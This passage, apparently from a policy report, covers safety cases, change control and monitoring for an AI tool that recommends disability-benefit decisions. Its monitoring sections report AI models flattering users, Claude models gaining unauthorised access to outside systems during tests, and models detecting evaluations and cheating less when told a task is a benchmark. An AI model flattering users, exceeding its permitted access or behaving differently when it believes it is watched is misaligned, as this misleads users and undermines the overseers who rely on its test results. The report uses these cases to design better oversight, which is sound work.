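The figure 7.85 follows from the two percentages in the standard. With error rates of 1% and 1.5%, the agency would need about 7,700 claims for each model, or 15,400 altogether. The number is large because errors are rare. With only 1,000 claims per model, the agency would expect 10 errors from the old model and 15 from the new one, and chance alone could easily produce that gap.

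Some of that luck comes from one model getting harder claims than the other. The agency can remove it by giving both models the same claims. The comparison then depends only on the claims that exactly one model gets wrong. If *d* is the share of such claims, the agency needs about 7.85 × *d* / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)² claims in total.

| Share of the old model's errors that the new model repeats | Claims on which exactly one model errs | Claims needed |
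|---|---|---|
| Almost none, only by coincidence | 2.5% | 7,700 |
| Half | 1.5% | 4,700 |
| Four-fifths | 0.9% | 2,800 |
| All | 0.5% | 1,600 |

Even in the worst of these cases, the agency needs half as many claims as before, because it can use the same 7,700 for both models. The agency needs far fewer if the new model mostly repeats the old one's errors. Two models from the same vendor may well share many errors, but the agency cannot assume this, so it should prepare 7,700 claims.

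Testing both models on the same claims also saves most of the work of checking their answers. The tool recommends either approval or denial, so when the models agree, they are both right or both wrong. The agency's panel of three adjudicators has to decide only the claims on which the models disagree. If that is 5% of 7,700, the panel reads 385 files instead of 7,700. This shows the agency the difference in accuracy between the models, but not how often both are wrong. To measure that, the agency still needs the full panel decisions from its original test or a new sample.

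A test with an 80% chance of detecting a rise still has a 20% chance of missing it, and a smaller test would miss it more often. A rule that required fresh approval only when the agency found a rise would therefore reward careless testing. Instead, the agency should have to rule out a rise of half a percentage point, as in the comparison with unaided officers. If both models have a true error rate of 1%, this takes about 6,200 claims per model when the models are tested on separate samples, and fewer when they are tested on the same claims.

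### Whether 30 days is enough

Thirty days is enough to compare the models' recommendations if the agency already has a store of randomly chosen closed claims that the vendor has never seen, a secure system to run them on, and adjudicators who are free to help. The models could process 7,700 claims within days. If three adjudicators each spent an hour on every one of the 385 disagreements, the review would take 1,155 hours, or about a month's work for seven people. An agency that began collecting claims on the day it received the notice would probably run out of time.

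The test would still be too small to compare the models on small groups. For example, the 2% of claimants who need an interpreter would account for only about 154 of the 7,700 claims. The agency would have to add claims from such groups to its store in advance.

Testing the officers would take longer than testing the model. The agency's original trial of whether officers catch wrong recommendations lasted three months. Its results may not apply to a new model, which can make different mistakes and explain them more persuasively. Wrongful denials could rise even if the new model is more accurate. Suppose its error rate is 0.5%, but officers who rarely see an error grow less careful and miss three in ten instead of one in ten. The agency would then wrongly deny 3,000 people a year instead of 2,000.

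Someone also has to review and accept the revised safety case. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took three months. An agency with existing evidence and a familiar reviewer could be much quicker, but a new officer trial and a review would still take about four months together. The 15 days for a minor version are only enough to compare recommendations. Version numbers are also a poor guide to risk, since a small update can greatly affect one agency's work.

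An agency could ask for 120 days in the contract, or pay the vendor to keep the old model running. It could also run a model with published weights on its own servers. Nobody else could then withdraw the model, but the agency would need staff to maintain it. If the old model becomes unavailable before the agency finishes testing the new one, officers have to work without recommendations for a while. The agency needs enough officers to do this, or the backlog would pressure it to accept the new model whatever the tests showed. It should include this arrangement in the original safety case.

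### A version of the reactor test for AI

The eight nuclear criteria can be adapted to a federal AI tool. Under such a rule, an agency could change the tool, or the way its staff use it, without fresh approval only if the safety case's conditions still held. The agency would also have to show in writing, before the change, that it would not:

- raise the rate of any harm in the safety case by more than a margin stated there, either overall or for a group that the case considers separately;
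- make a harm more serious or harder to reverse;
- create a kind of harm that the case does not cover;
- weaken a safeguard that the case relies on, including people's work;
- change how the agency measures any of these things.

The agency would measure each change against the system in the original safety case, so that small increases in risk do not add up unnoticed. This differs from the nuclear rule. Someone outside the project would sign the evaluation, and the agency would send a summary to whoever approved the original case within 30 days. Reactor operators may take two years to send theirs, which would be far too long for software that can change every month.

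| Change to the disability tool | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor moves the same model to faster servers in the same secure system | Passes | The recommendations on a large set of stored claims are identical |
| The agency lowers the officers' limit from 12 claims a day to ten | Passes | The limit stays within the safety case and gives officers more time to check |
| An engineer corrects a fault that misprinted some dates on the officers' screens | Passes | The model receives the same records as before, and the officers see the right dates |
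| The vendor replaces the model | Needs a new case | The safety case covers only version 4, and the new model may make different errors |
| A manager raises the limit to 16 claims a day | Needs a new case | Officers may miss more errors, although the software is the same |
| The vendor lets the tool search the internet for information about claimants | Needs a new case | Medical details could leak in the searches, and the tool could confuse two people with the same name |

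A new safety case can reuse some evidence from the old one. If the vendor replaced the model, the agency could probably keep its evidence on appeals and most of its evidence on network security, but it would have to repeat the tests of recommendations, officers and discrimination.

The hardest objection to borrowing the reactor test is that nobody can tell from the description of a model update what it will do. An engineer who replaces a pump can trace the pipes and cables connected to it and list the accidents in which it plays a part, but the effects of changing a language model can't be traced this way. When a vendor retrains the model to read tables better, the retraining changes parameters that also affect how it reads a letter from a psychiatrist. The agency could not tell from the vendor's release notes whether the update created a new kind of harm.

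In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, partly to improve its personality. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. Tests and small user trials had looked good before the release. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. If OpenAI could not predict the effect of its own update, a benefits agency would have little chance of doing so from a summary of the change.

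This is a good reason not to let an agency approve a new or retrained model based only on its description. The test still works for many changes that don't alter the model. An agency can judge a new caseload limit or a corrected screen much as a reactor operator judges a change to a pump. Rewording the agency's standing instructions to the model is harder to judge, though, because a few words can alter the model's answers to questions those words do not mention.

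For changes that do affect the model's behaviour, the agency could use the FDA's approach and get a plan approved in advance. The plan might allow the vendor to retrain the existing model on newer medical vocabulary under three conditions. A test on fresh claims would have to rule out a rise of half a percentage point in errors, no group in the safety case could do worse by more than a set margin, and officers would still have to catch planted errors. If the retrained model met all three conditions, the agency could switch to it without another review. Otherwise, the agency would keep the old version or write a new safety case.

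Such a plan still depends on someone choosing the right tests, and OpenAI's plan left out the test that mattered. This kind of plan therefore suits modest updates to a model the agency already knows. A wholly new model should need a new safety case even if it passes every test in the old plan, because those tests were designed to catch the old model's mistakes.

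## When behaviour changes without an announced change

Change control depends on somebody knowing about the change. The disability agency's tool could start making more mistakes even though nobody at the agency had proposed or approved a change, and in some cases even though the software was the same. There are at least five possible causes, and each damages a different part of the safety case.

| Cause | Example | What fails in the safety case | What could reveal it |
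|---|---|---|---|
| Silent update | The vendor adjusts version 4 but keeps the number | The description of the system, because the evidence is about software the agency no longer runs | Running the same stored claims every night |
| New instructions or tools around the same model | An engineer rewrites the tool's standing instructions | The step from tests of the model to a claim about the whole tool | Running the same stored claims every night |
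| Different cases | More claimants send notes from video consultations | The assumption that future claims will resemble the test claims | Counts of each type of record |
| Deference by staff | Officers stop reading the files behind the recommendations | The sub-claim that officers catch most errors | Planted errors |
| A weakness found only in use | The tool misreads a form that no test claim contained | The search for defeaters, which missed one | Random re-checks, complaints and appeals |

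A change in the cases can do a lot of damage even if the tool stays the same. Suppose the tool wrongly recommends denial in 0.8% of claims with ordinary records and 4.8% of claims with notes from video consultations. If video notes make up 5% of claims, the overall error rate is 1%, the most the safety case allows. If their share grows to 20%, the overall rate rises to 1.6%. Officers who still miss one error in ten would then wrongly deny 3,200 people a year instead of 2,000. If the officers also grew careless and missed two in ten, the number would be 6,400. Repeating the agency's original test would not reveal the increase, because the tool and the test cases would be the same as before.

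### Incidents from 2025 and 2026

Customers had little chance to prepare for OpenAI's overly flattering GPT-4o update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effects to be fairly subtle. It began releasing the update in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

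OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the flattery. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Testing the changes one at a time would therefore not have been enough.

OpenAI noticed within three days partly because it was watching feedback from users. A disability claimant never sees the tool's recommendation, so they cannot give it a thumbs-down. The agency would decide about 27,000 claims in the five days between the start of OpenAI's release and the end of the rollback.

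In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. xAI blamed an update "independent of the underlying language model", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a change to the code surrounding the model restored old instructions for Grok not to worry about offending people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI noticed the bad replies the next morning. The change was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot, and staff then experimented with the instructions to find the lines responsible.

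Six days after the posts, xAI announced a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million and said its products were available to every federal agency, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025). A GSA official told FedScoop that GSA approves "model families" that pass its evaluations. Those evaluations can show what a family's models tend to do, but they could not have caught this fault because it was in the instructions given to the model.

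The faulty instructions affected Grok's public account on X, and there is no sign that federal users received them. GSA (2025) announced in September that each agency could buy Grok for $0.42, but The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported that GSA had kept it off the shared USAi platform, largely because of safety concerns. Senator Warren (2026) cited reported concerns at GSA and the National Security Agency in a March letter objecting to Grok's use in classified systems.

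People using Grok 4 also found that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before saying what it thought about a topic. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported on 15 July that xAI had changed the instructions again after criticism. A test of factual accuracy would be unlikely to include questions about what Grok thinks.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was surprised to find that AI models had acted against real people who had nothing to do with its cybersecurity tests. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. AISI had given the models internet access to make the tests realistic. It paused its highest-risk tests, tightened internet controls and added real-time monitoring. By 1 October it was able to resume most of the work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous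 capabilities* (2026).

Problems can take much longer to find when nobody is checking the right records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems because a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August, after an earlier search had missed the relevant transcripts.

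### When the test itself changes the behaviour

Evidence from before deployment may not accurately describe later behaviour, even if the model, the cases and the staff stay the same. One reason is that a test of a few thousand claims can easily miss a rare fault.

Another reason is that a model may recognise a test. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* warned that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor were weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

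A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested and still behave as it would in real use. The evidence on whether behaviour changes is thin but worrying. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment on a single task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but the rate fell to 7% when the instructions included a line describing the task as part of a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). peralice calls the work very tentative.

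In 43% of transcripts, Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August about earlier models, lists among its limitations the possibility that test awareness is more common than the company believes.

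This casts doubt on a safety case's inference that a system that did well in tests will do well in use. The disability agency is fairly well placed to handle this, because its test files are real claims. It could send them through the live system in the ordinary format, which would give the model few clues that it is being tested. It could also run the same claims with and without a label marking them as a test. If the tool made noticeably more errors without the label, the agency would have to discount all its evidence from labelled tests. Matching results would be reassuring only about the clues the agency had thought to remove.

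### Keeping the safety case current

In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for frontier AI, which developers would revise as the system changes. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, the proposal uses "checkable safety arguments" to link claims to live measurements called safety performance indicators. Revision is partly automated, and the worked example concerns cyber risks.

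In the disability example, software could read each officer's caseload from the agency's records every evening and compare it with the limit of 12 claims a day. The agency could link the sub-claim that officers catch most errors to the share of planted errors that officers accept. If either measurement went out of range, staff would know which part of the safety case to re-examine.

Lee and colleagues developed a related pattern at CSIRO for systems that keep evolving. Its top claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The owner supports the claim by showing that:

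- the update went through a formal change-control procedure, with a way to reverse it;
- safety tests found no statistically significant decline from the previous version or an alternative system;
- live indicators have stayed within limits set in advance;
- an audit trail records that someone checked and approved the revised case.

The pattern would be useful for updates that the vendor announces. For these, the agency should also have to rule out a rise in errors above a stated size, as it would when replacing a model, rather than just fail to find a significant decline in performance. When the cause is a silent update, a new kind of claim or a tired officer, there is no "update U" to start the process, and only the live indicators could reveal the problem.

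### From a measurement to a decision

The cheapest useful check is to run the same 500 stored claims through the tool every night and compare its recommendations with those from the approved version. The agency does not need to know the correct decisions. A few recommendations will differ even if the tool has not changed, because language models can answer the same question differently on different days. If five normally differ by chance, an alert at 15 would give a false alarm less than once a decade. This check could reveal an unannounced update or altered instructions within a day. It would not detect a change that made the explanations more persuasive to officers but did not affect the recommendations.

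To measure actual errors, the agency could take a random sample of 1,000 decided claims each week and have a senior adjudicator decide each one again without seeing the tool's answer. The other two panel members need to read only the files that the tool recommended denying and the first adjudicator would approve. If there are 50 of these files and each reading takes an hour, the work takes 1,100 hours a week, or about 28 full-time staff.

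At an error rate of 1%, the agency would expect ten errors in each sample, with some variation by chance. It has to choose the number of errors that triggers an alert.

| Errors that trigger an alert | False alarms a year if the rate is still 1% | Chance of an alert each week if the rate rises to 1.5% | Chance of an alert each week if the rate rises to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 or more | 7 | 64% | 94% |
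| 16 or more | 2.5 | 43% | 85% |
| 18 or more | 0.7 | 25% | 70% |

Suppose the agency chooses 16. An alert should go the same day to someone outside the project, since the project's manager may prefer to wait and see whether the count improves. The reviewer checks that the count is right, then looks for a cause in the nightly test, the mix of records and the officers' caseloads. Meanwhile, the adjudicators start on a second sample.

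Suspending the tool at the first alert would probably be a mistake. Suppose each officer decides 12 claims a day with the tool and nine without it. The agency decides about 38,500 claims a week, so suspending the tool for a week would delay about 9,600 of them. If the error rate had really doubled, leaving the tool on for that week would cause about 38 extra wrongful denials. People could reasonably disagree about which is worse, so the agency should decide in the safety case, before an alert occurs.

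If the agency suspends the tool only when a second sample also contains at least 16 errors, it would suspend the tool needlessly about once in eight years instead of two or three times a year. But two samples in a row would reveal a doubled error rate only 72% of the time. For some harms, such as one claimant's medical records being found outside the agency's systems, the agency should suspend the tool immediately.

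Restoring the old version helps only if the software has changed. If the cause is video notes, the agency can stop using the tool on those files. If officers have grown careless, it can cut their caseload. M-25-21 requires monitoring but does not set thresholds for any of these decisions. An article on Grok in Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that under the administration's own AI policy, agencies may not keep using a system once evidence shows that its risks are incompatible with the governing standards. That principle is easier to apply if the agency has decided beforehand what evidence would be enough.

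Without a well-chosen threshold, a search can also flag more results than people can review. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and the first pass flagged 9.2 million of them. At one minute per transcript, people would have needed about 85 years of working time to review those. Claude carried out a second pass, which found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

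### Late harms and missing answers

An agency often learns of wrongful denials only when claimants win appeals, which can take months. If appeals take six months and the tool's error rate doubles, the agency would wrongly deny an extra 1,000 people before the first of the new appeals was decided. At the appeal rates assumed earlier, fewer than half of those errors would appear in the appeal figures. The weekly re-check would find errors much faster, though it would still miss people who qualify but have thin medical records.

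Live monitoring also needs correct answers to compare the tool's output with, and most measures that are easy to collect don't provide them. One such measure is how often officers rightly overrule the tool. If the tool errs on 1% of claims and officers catch 90% of the errors, they rightly overrule it on 0.9% of claims. If that figure halves to 0.45%, the tool may have improved and now err on only 0.5% of claims, which would cut the wrongful denials caused by its errors from 2,000 a year to 1,000. Or officers may now catch only 45% of the errors, which would raise wrongful denials to 11,000. The agency would need planted errors or re-decided claims to tell which had happened.

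When no one can say what the right answer is, Lee and colleagues suggest measuring other things, such as whether the system gives the same answer to a reworded question, how it performs on controlled tasks, and how well it withstands deliberate attempts to make it fail. These measures can show that a system has changed, but they are weaker evidence that its answers are right, because a tool that denied every claim would also be consistent.

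Monitoring is harder still for AI agents that carry out long tasks alone, because an agency may have to judge thousands of small actions instead of one recommendation. Developers commonly use another AI model to review an agent's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties this monitoring relies on are weakening faster than they expected. An agency using such an agent could not assume the system was safe because the monitor had flagged no problems.

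A safety case that changes constantly may also never get a proper review. If an agency revised its case every week, reviewers who needed three months, as Google DeepMind's did, would be commenting on a version about 13 revisions old. Lee and colleagues acknowledge related difficulties, including too much incoming evidence and the complexity of automatically revising arguments when a system's behaviour changes. They suggest that language models could draft the updates, but note that people would still need to review the drafts for accuracy and traceability.

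The agency can avoid much of this by letting the data change while keeping the argument fixed. New weekly error counts could enter the safety case automatically, but the claims, thresholds, measurement methods and planned responses would stay as the reviewer approved them. If the agency wanted to raise its alert level from 16 errors to 18 after a bad month, it would need new approval.

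## Whether safety cases make systems safer, and at what cost

Officer trials, weekly re-checks and outside reviews would cost the disability agency a lot of money and staff time. They are worth it only if they prevent enough harm. The argument for a federal requirement has four premises:

1. Writing out the argument exposes gaps that the agency would otherwise overlook.
2. An agency that has to persuade someone will fix the problems it finds.
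3. Reviewers catch faults that the authors miss.
4. The harm prevented outweighs the cost and the delay.

An agency can find faults in a system by writing a safety case or by having others review it, so requiring safety cases could still work if one of these failed. The requirement would not work if nobody fixed the faults, or if the delay it caused hurt more people than the fixes protected.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

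The failure that most resembles the federal setting involved a British military aircraft. The government operated the aircraft and paid a contractor to write much of its safety case.

*Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) describes the final flight of Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, over Helmand Province in Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. Within 90 seconds of the end of mid-air refuelling, the crew received almost simultaneous warnings of fire and of smoke or hydraulic mist. They sent a mayday call and turned towards Kandahar airfield. Six minutes after the first warning, a Harrier crew saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people on board died.

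Fuel had probably overflowed during the refuelling and reached a pipe carrying very hot air. The fire began in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic extinguisher. The design flaws behind it dated from about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

The safety case should have identified this danger. Regulations of September 2002 required one for every military aircraft, so that potentially catastrophic hazards would be dealt with before they caused an accident. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract from the official review in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books).

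Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led that review, published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009, three years after the crash. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces its executive summary, which calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot pipe. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not disclose how much remained.

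The ministry's team could have discovered this by reading the reports carefully, but it did not. It had put a relatively junior person in charge, and it later rated the fire risk as "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. In November 2004, while the work was under way, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

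Haddon-Cave found that many people assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who believed this had little reason to treat the safety case as more than paperwork. The ministry was also reorganising itself and trying to cut the cost of supporting its equipment by 20% in five years.

The people involved had identified the danger and given it a number, but nobody investigated it properly. The ministry both operated the aircraft and accepted the safety case, so it didn't have to persuade anyone outside, and its independent adviser did not read the material. An agency that relies on a vendor's evidence to accept the risk of its own AI tool could fail in the same ways.

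Yet Haddon-Cave also concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230. He proposed to keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", bring the work in-house and make the documents short, accessible and proportionate to the risk. The government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations, but the ministry later rejected Risk Cases, according to Feakins and colleagues. The armed forces still write safety cases for aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority's manual for this work, *MASSC*, uses Nimrod as an example in its chapter on common pitfalls.

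### What studies have found

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reviewed the research in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021) and concluded that the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak. All three work at the University of York, a centre of safety case research, so they had no obvious reason to play down the evidence. The main study of effectiveness they found, published by NASA in 2017, relied on earlier literature and on interviews with practitioners about their own work. Habli and his colleagues considered reports of successful large projects little more than detailed anecdotes.

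They list the lack of controlled studies among the obstacles to a better answer. A company running one would have to assure the same system twice, once with a safety case and once without, and then wait years for accidents that might never happen. Habli and colleagues outline a more modest study of aircraft software. Each project would write a structured safety case, keep a detailed hazard log, or follow the DO-178C guideline. Researchers would compare how well the engineers understood the dangers, then count safety incidents caused by software over five years. It is unclear who would pay for this. Most other safety methods lack such evidence too, so its absence is not in itself a reason to prefer a checklist.

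Offshore oil allows a rough comparison, because Britain required safety cases throughout 2004 to 2009 and the United States did not. The US presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster reported in 2011 that the death rate per hour worked in those years was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones. Many of the same companies worked in both.

The difference is large, but safety cases may explain little of it. The European figure covers countries with other regulatory systems, and working conditions differ between the regions. Many offshore deaths also result from ordinary accidents such as falls, whereas Britain introduced safety cases after Piper Alpha mainly to prevent fires and explosions. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, testimony from a safety engineer who had advised the commission, warns that companies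 often mistake a low rate of workplace injuries for a sign that they are protected against major accidents.

In *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety*, Liberati, Martin and colleagues (2023) studied the first documented attempt to write safety cases for clinical pathways, the series of steps in a patient's care. They used 143 interviews and 13 safety cases from a programme in British hospitals. Writing the safety cases helped clinical teams identify hazards, including some that had been hidden, but it required scarce skills and time.

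The teams had more trouble fixing what they found. Front-line staff could not solve some of the problems, and others seemed beyond even a hospital board's control. Senior leaders also had to decide whether to spend money on a predicted danger or on one that had already hurt patients. *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* reports that teams in four of the programme's hospitals planned 42 measures to control risks. This is some evidence that the analysis led to action, but not that the action protected patients.

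Liberati and colleagues' study was qualitative and had no comparison group, so it could not measure whether safety cases reduced harm. A charity funded the programme, and no hospital needed a regulator to accept its safety case before treating patients. The study gives fairly good support to the premise that writing a safety case exposes gaps, but it cannot show what hospitals would have done if a regulator could have refused them permission.

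A federal agency could face the same problem. The disability agency's author might find that claimants with thin medical records need new examinations, but the author might have no budget for them. If the official who controlled the budget also needed the case accepted before using the tool, the examinations would be more likely to happen.

The evidence suggests that the value of a review depends heavily on the reviewer. The team that examined Google DeepMind's safety case spent months on it and found serious gaps. QinetiQ did not read the Nimrod reports. Key FAA engineers lacked information about Boeing's software on the 737 MAX. A rule that requires only a reviewer's signature could produce any of these results.

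### Does the author look only for good news?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known critic of safety cases. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson 2011) defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. Leveson thinks asking for such an argument is a mistake because it encourages confirmation bias. In her view, people who set out to prove that a system is safe favour the evidence that it is. Her lecture slides from about the same time, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, add that "there is always a way to argue that something is safe".

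The slides also say that the Nimrod investigation blamed the accident primarily on the use of safety cases, which overstates Haddon-Cave's findings. He blamed design flaws, budget cuts and careless work as well, and thought a good safety case would have prevented the crash.

Leveson proposes using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to search for ways the system could cause harm. The analyst first diagrams who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller receives back. The analyst next lists the constraints on behaviour that would prevent accidents, then looks for situations in which the system would violate one, including those in which every component works as intended.

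In the disability example, one constraint would be that officers must not deny a claim when important evidence is missing. Suppose a clinic sends only half of a claimant's records. The tool summarises them accurately, and the officer reads them carefully and follows the rules, but the claimant still loses benefits. An accuracy test would not reveal the problem because neither the tool nor the officer made a mistake. An analyst who traced how information reaches the officer might notice that nobody checks whether the records are complete.

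Leveson reports that analysts used STPA to look for ways a new American missile defence system could launch by accident. They found so many that testing and deployment had to wait six months. This is good evidence that the method finds dangers, although it comes from the method's inventor and does not compare STPA with a safety case.

Safety case researchers accept part of her criticism. Habli and colleagues call confirmation bias a credible concern, but they reject the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of a project. One of them later built the search for danger into the method. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, describes six stages:

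1. Write one level of the argument about the system's risks.
2. Look for anything that could undermine it.
3. Decide how to deal with each challenge.
4. Carry out those decisions, then return to the first stage for the next level.
5. Have someone independent review the result.
6. Monitor the system in use and update the case.

Hawkins illustrates this with an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and the next level covers dangerously low blood sugar, dangerously high blood sugar and infection. Before adding more detail, the author has to challenge that level, for example by checking whether it is missing a hazard. Hawkins also wants authors to keep the argument about risk separate from supporting material, such as staff qualifications, so that readers can find the main reasoning. He demonstrates the method on a simplified example and does not test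 whether authors who use it find more hazards.

Others think Leveson has singled out safety cases for confirmation bias, a general human failing. Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, asked why the engineers who approve aircraft designs on the FAA's behalf do not suffer badly from the same bias. The 737 MAX crashes later weakened his example. In the same discussion, another engineer agreed that confirmation bias was a problem but saw it in every kind of regulation. This engineer recalled that on a three-year rail project with 50 people, the safety case helped the team make sure it had covered everything as people came and went.

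The reply is fair, but Leveson is still right that the starting question matters. People who ask "How do we show that this tool is safe?" look for different things than people who ask "How could this tool hurt someone?" An agency needs to ask both, because an official cannot judge from a list of dangers alone whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It could use STPA to find the dangers and the safety case to explain what it did about each one. Sujan and colleagues make the related suggestion that, in health care, safety cases may work better for setting out risks than for proving to a regulator that the risks are acceptable.

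### Safety cases from AI developers

Feakins and colleagues, who also work at York, argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the method. Some of the published examples rely too much on tests of finished models and skip the argument. One template goes straight from the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack to the evidence, without explaining why the evidence is enough.

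Another problem is that some authors consider only catastrophes. One influential proposal defines a catastrophe as an event that causes billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A chatbot that flatters vulnerable users could harm them psychologically without coming close to that threshold. Most of the harm a federal benefits tool could do would also fall below it.

Feakins and colleagues want developers to start identifying hazards before they train a model and continue until they retire it. The developer would first try to remove each hazard, then reduce its likelihood or severity, and finally record the remaining risk and who accepts it. For example, if a model might help someone build a chemical weapon, the developer cannot remove every relevant fact from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because that training is imperfect, the developer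 adds further safeguards. Someone with authority then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

An agency that buys a finished model cannot change how the vendor trained it, but the agency can remove hazards by changing how it uses the tool. For example, the disability agency could limit the tool to recommending approvals permanently, not only during a waiver. This choice is easiest before the agency signs a contract and plans its staffing around the tool, so the agency should start the safety case then.

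Feakins and colleagues also point out that the best-known proposals for AI safety cases justify the method by its use in other industries. AI developers cannot appeal to those industries' experience if they do not adopt their techniques. But Habli, a co-author of this critique, wrote in 2021 that the benefits in those industries were largely unproven. Following established practice would make AI safety cases more thorough, but it is still unknown how much harm that would prevent.

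### What the work costs

Costs vary enormously, and nuclear power is at the top of the range. NuScale said in 2020 that it had spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of work on the information for its application to certify a small reactor design. The application was about 12,000 pages, and the NRC took about three and a half years to review it. Much of that money paid for engineering that any reactor would need, so only part of it was the cost of persuading the regulator.

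The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft cost £400,000. At that price, safety cases for all 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 federal inventories would cost about £180 million, before inflation. The federal government could afford this, since it spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology. But the actual cost could be much lower, because many AI tools are simpler than an aircraft, or much higher, because the Nimrod work was badly done and a sound safety case might have cost more. Costs may also grow over time. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid warned decades ago in *Safety Case Development* that safety cases were becoming larger, more complex and more expensive.

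England's health service spends too little on clinical safety. Its hospital trusts have about 80 digital tools for each full-time clinical safety officer. An officer who works 220 days a year therefore has less than three days a year for each tool.

The disability agency could probably afford a thorough safety case. Having three adjudicators read each of 3,000 test files would occupy about five people for a year, and the weekly re-checks would need another 28. The tool would save about 250 posts by raising each officer's output from nine claims a day to 12, so the checks would use about an eighth of the saving.

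A small agency might not have enough staff to test an AI tool for a safety case. Suppose it decides 5,000 claims a year, which takes about two officers using the tool. To support a limit of one wrongful denial per 1,000 claims, it would still need about 3,000 test cases with no wrongful denials, because that number depends on the limit and not on the agency's size. Testing the tool would take more than twice as many people as deciding the claims.

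### The case against a requirement

The strongest objection is that delay also hurts people. Suppose 1 million of the disability agency's claimants qualify for benefits each year, and the tool would reduce the share who are wrongly denied from 5% to 3%. The tool would then prevent 20,000 wrongful denials a year, so a six-month wait for approval would cause 10,000. Those people would never know that they were denied benefits because of a safety review, and no inquiry would investigate it.

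The delay could still be worthwhile if the safety case stopped a bad tool. Suppose a faulty tool would raise wrongful denials from 5% to 8%, and the agency would use it for two years before discovering the fault. Stopping it would prevent 60,000 wrongful denials. On these figures, a six-month delay prevents more harm than it causes only if at least one in seven safety cases would stop a tool this bad. With a one-month delay, one in 37 would be enough. These rates count only faults that the agency's existing tests would have missed. Nobody has measured how often safety cases find such faults, but an agency can shorten the delay by writing the case while it develops the tool.

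Skilled staff are also scarce. The people who can write a good safety case can also test tools, talk to vendors and investigate complaints. An agency with one capable statistician might protect the public better by having that person test three tools than write a long safety case for one. If the agency hired consultants to write it, it could end up with a document that none of its own officials understood.

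A busy official who receives a polished 200-page document with diagrams may also assume that somebody must have thought the matter through, and not judge it for themselves. Leveson calls the worst version of this a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe.

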